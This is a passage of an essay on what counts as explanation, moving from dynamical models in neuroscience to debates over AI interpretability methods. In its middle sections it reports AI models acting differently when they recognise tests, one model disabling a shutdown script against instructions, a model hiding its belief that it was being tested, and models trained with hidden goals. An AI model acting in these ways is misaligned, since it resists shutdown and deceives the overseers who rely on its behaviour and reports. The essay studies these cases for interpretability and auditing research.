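dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

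Here φ is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle, and the ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. The fingers can always settle in step (φ = 0), but they can settle in opposition (φ = 180°) only while b/a is above ¼. The equation predicts the switch even though it has no terms for muscles or nerves.

David Kaplan and Carl Craver deny that this is an explanation. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), they require a model's variables to correspond to the parts of a mechanism, or to their activities, properties or organisation. The relations between the variables must also correspond to causal relations in the mechanism. Without this requirement, they argue, we would confuse explanation with prediction. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it.

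Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein defended a more permissive standard in *After the Philosophy of Mind* (2008). In their view, a model explains a phenomenon if it accurately describes the phenomenon and predicts what would have happened under different conditions. The second condition already rules out the barometer in one respect, because forcing its needle down would not cause a storm.

Lauren Ross answers Kaplan and Craver with a different example in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (2015). Some neurons can fire at arbitrarily low rates when their input is just above the threshold for firing. These cells have different ion channels, but mathematicians can reduce models of all of them to the same simple equation near that threshold. Ross argues that this reduction explains why such different cells behave alike, because it shows which details make no difference. A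 complete account of one cell's channels wouldn't explain the similarity.

The two-neuron memory, whose fixed points form a line attractor, gives both sides a clear test case. Each neuron keeps 0.75 of its activation and passes 0.25 to the other, so the sum a + b stays constant. Kaplan and Craver's standard requires the sum to correspond to something in the mechanism. It easily does, because any quantity calculated from the activations is a property of the neurons taken together. The standard also has a causal requirement, which is harder to meet. Adding 0.1 to A and subtracting 0.1 from B at the resting state (0.5, 0.5) leaves the sum unchanged, and the network returns to that state. Adding 0.1 to both moves the network to (0.6, 0.6), where it stays. Both results match the dynamical account and follow from the connections, so Kaplan and Craver should accept that account as an explanation.

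Ross would ask why many networks have such a memory. In a network of any size, if each neuron's outgoing weights add up to 1, including its weight to itself, activation is only redistributed and the total can't change. For example, A could keep 0.9 of its activation and pass 0.1 to B, while B keeps 0.6 and passes 0.4 to A. After a pulse of 1 to A, the activations go through (0.9, 0.1) and (0.85, 0.15) and settle at (0.8, 0.2), which still adds up to 1. The individual weights determine where the network settles, but the memory depends only on each neuron's total outgoing weight.

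Kaplan and Craver could accept this account too, because the total of a neuron's outgoing weights is a fact about the mechanism. The dispute here is mostly about emphasis. It is more substantial where nobody has derived the dynamics from the connections, as with the line attractor in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, which Mante and colleagues inferred from an artificial network. By Kaplan and Craver's standard, that is at most a sketch of an explanation. To meet even Chemero and Silberstein's standard, it must correctly predict what the animals would do under different conditions.

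The sentiment networks are closer to Ross's case, because nearly all of them had a line attractor despite their different designs. But Maheswaranathan and colleagues observed this similarity without proving that the networks had to share it. Ross's argument depends on a derivation that shows why the differences are irrelevant.

Whether one can ignore a detail also depends on the question. Papo and Buldú (2025), in *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience*, discuss the idea from physics that very different systems can share the same large-scale behaviour, so most microscopic details don't affect it. They warn that treating all the nodes of a brain network as identical can mislead at scales where individual nodes do the processing. The three four-neuron networks with the same equation for κ are a simple example, since their differences matter only when a neuron fails.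 The philosophers' dispute is therefore not quite the same as the choice between Barack and Krakauer's two views. A Hopfieldian can, and sometimes must, meet Kaplan and Craver's standard by showing how the connections produce the dynamics.

### Judging explanations by their use

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved away from the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's new approach, in which researchers choose a safety problem, find a measurable task to stand in for it, and try the simplest methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had made their reconstructions of activations more accurate. But nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful, so the team couldn't tell whether it was making progress.

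Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better than a simple steering vector.

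The direction was enough to show that the 0% could not be trusted. It doesn't explain how Claude recognises a test or how this changes its behaviour. The true rate may not be 8% either, because subtracting the direction may have removed only part of the awareness or disturbed something else.

In another case, Google DeepMind researchers explained a model's behaviour without analysing its neurons or internal states. While solving a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, so the explanation passed a test by intervention even though they had changed only the prompt.

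This method depends on the model writing down its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey concludes that researchers increasingly need methods that inspect activations directly. Yet Anthropic's team has shifted its priorities from decomposing models into components towards nearer-term safety work and descriptions at other levels of abstraction.

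Neither team's decision is strong evidence that explanation by parts is impossible. Nanda and colleagues can't rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering would succeed with more time, and they don't want everyone to stop. They argue mainly about how to use limited time if dangerous AI may arrive soon. The evidence on whether explanation by parts is adequate comes from specific predictions that failed, such as their expectation that detectors built from a few learned features would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

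One reader objected that nobody could have chosen Newton's or Darwin's work by its expected applications. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, warns that if methods must beat simple alternatives on a task, the survivors will be those that score well, whether or not they produce understanding. For instance, a detector that is right 99% of the time for unknown reasons would beat one that is right 95% of the time through a known mechanism. Nanda and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that a task can also measure understanding. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal had to find it.

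Supporters of more ambitious work have different goals. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposes designing good measures of interpretability and improving networks' scores on them, perhaps until a model like the original GPT is fully interpretable. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that AI urgently needs scientific theories, as structural engineers need models of wind shear. This is a good argument for theory, but not specifically for theories about parts, since engineers can model wind shear (a change in the wind's speed or direction over a distance) without tracking individual air molecules.

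Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons in open-weight models to detect harmful text and steer the models, without training anything or labelling examples. They chose the neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

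This difference makes sense because steering a model requires only the neuron's output vector, which is fixed, while detecting harmful text requires the neuron to fire on every kind of harmful text and on little else. The "John" neuron would work well for making a model say "John" but poorly for detecting passages about the Gospels, because it also fires for a password-cracking program. A trained classifier can combine many such imperfect signals.

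Good steering is therefore evidence that a researcher has understood a neuron's effect, but not that the neuron normally produces the behaviour. Weaker detection doesn't show that the neuron's description is wrong, since the description may be correct but cover only one of many signals that the model uses. Sam Marks defended sparse autoencoders in much the same way.

Shone and Dunlap's audits come closer to testing explanations. They compared models' neurons before and after further training, and the neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that this training had hidden in the models. They also tested methods of "unlearning", which is meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead, and neurons helped show how. A detector that only measured whether the model answered dangerous questions correctly could miss this difference, which is crucial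 to an auditor because someone might recover the hidden knowledge.

A method that doesn't divide the network into parts can also help auditors. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a whole activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions did better than those using the comparison methods.

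But accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The two models could come to use "the user is a doctor" as a code for something unrelated, and the reconstruction would be just as good. Both start as copies of the model under study, which makes them more likely to use words with their ordinary meanings but doesn't ensure it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with independent methods. A description of one state, like a probe, also doesn't show how the network reached that state.

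### Choosing a level by experiment

If different explanations suit different purposes, researchers could simply use several levels. Hu and colleagues are stricter, and their advice to test the choice of level is only one of their principles. The others separate questions that researchers often run together:

- How much does the result depend on the way it was measured?
- Does the network use the information that it represents?
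- What does a component do, beyond having an effect when someone removes it?
- How do the components' roles depend on one another?
- Which parts of the explanation stay the same across training runs, tasks and models?

A researcher may reconsider the level of explanation after answering the last question. If the components differ from one model to another but the algorithm stays the same, the algorithm may be the better explanation.

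These principles do help with some disputes. Two teams used tests of this kind: Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether rare and common tokens have separate mechanisms, and Dubreuil and colleagues asked which tasks need distinct groups of neurons. Both got clearer answers than a general argument about circuits or neuron types could have given. But they designed their tests without Hu and colleagues' framework, so the principles are better seen as a description of good practice than as a new way to settle arguments.

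Hu and colleagues give less help when explanations at two levels both succeed. Learned features and neurons each supported the two-step account of how a model gets from Dallas to Austin, and interventions on both worked. Checking the neighbouring level can't break the tie if both are sufficient. Hu and colleagues also don't specify how to weigh simplicity against faithfulness. If 200 neurons reproduce 95% of a behaviour and a simple curve reproduces 90%, the better explanation depends on whether the additional 5% matters to the person using it.

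The search for what stays the same also needs a limit, because vaguer explanations hold across more changes. "The network finds the earlier occurrence and copies what followed" remains true when different attention heads do this. "The network gives the right answer" is true of every network that succeeds at the task, but it explains nothing. A researcher who moves to a higher-level explanation should check that it still predicts the result of some change inside the network. The copying explanation does, because it predicts that changing the token after the earlier occurrence, or the network's representation of it, will change the answer.
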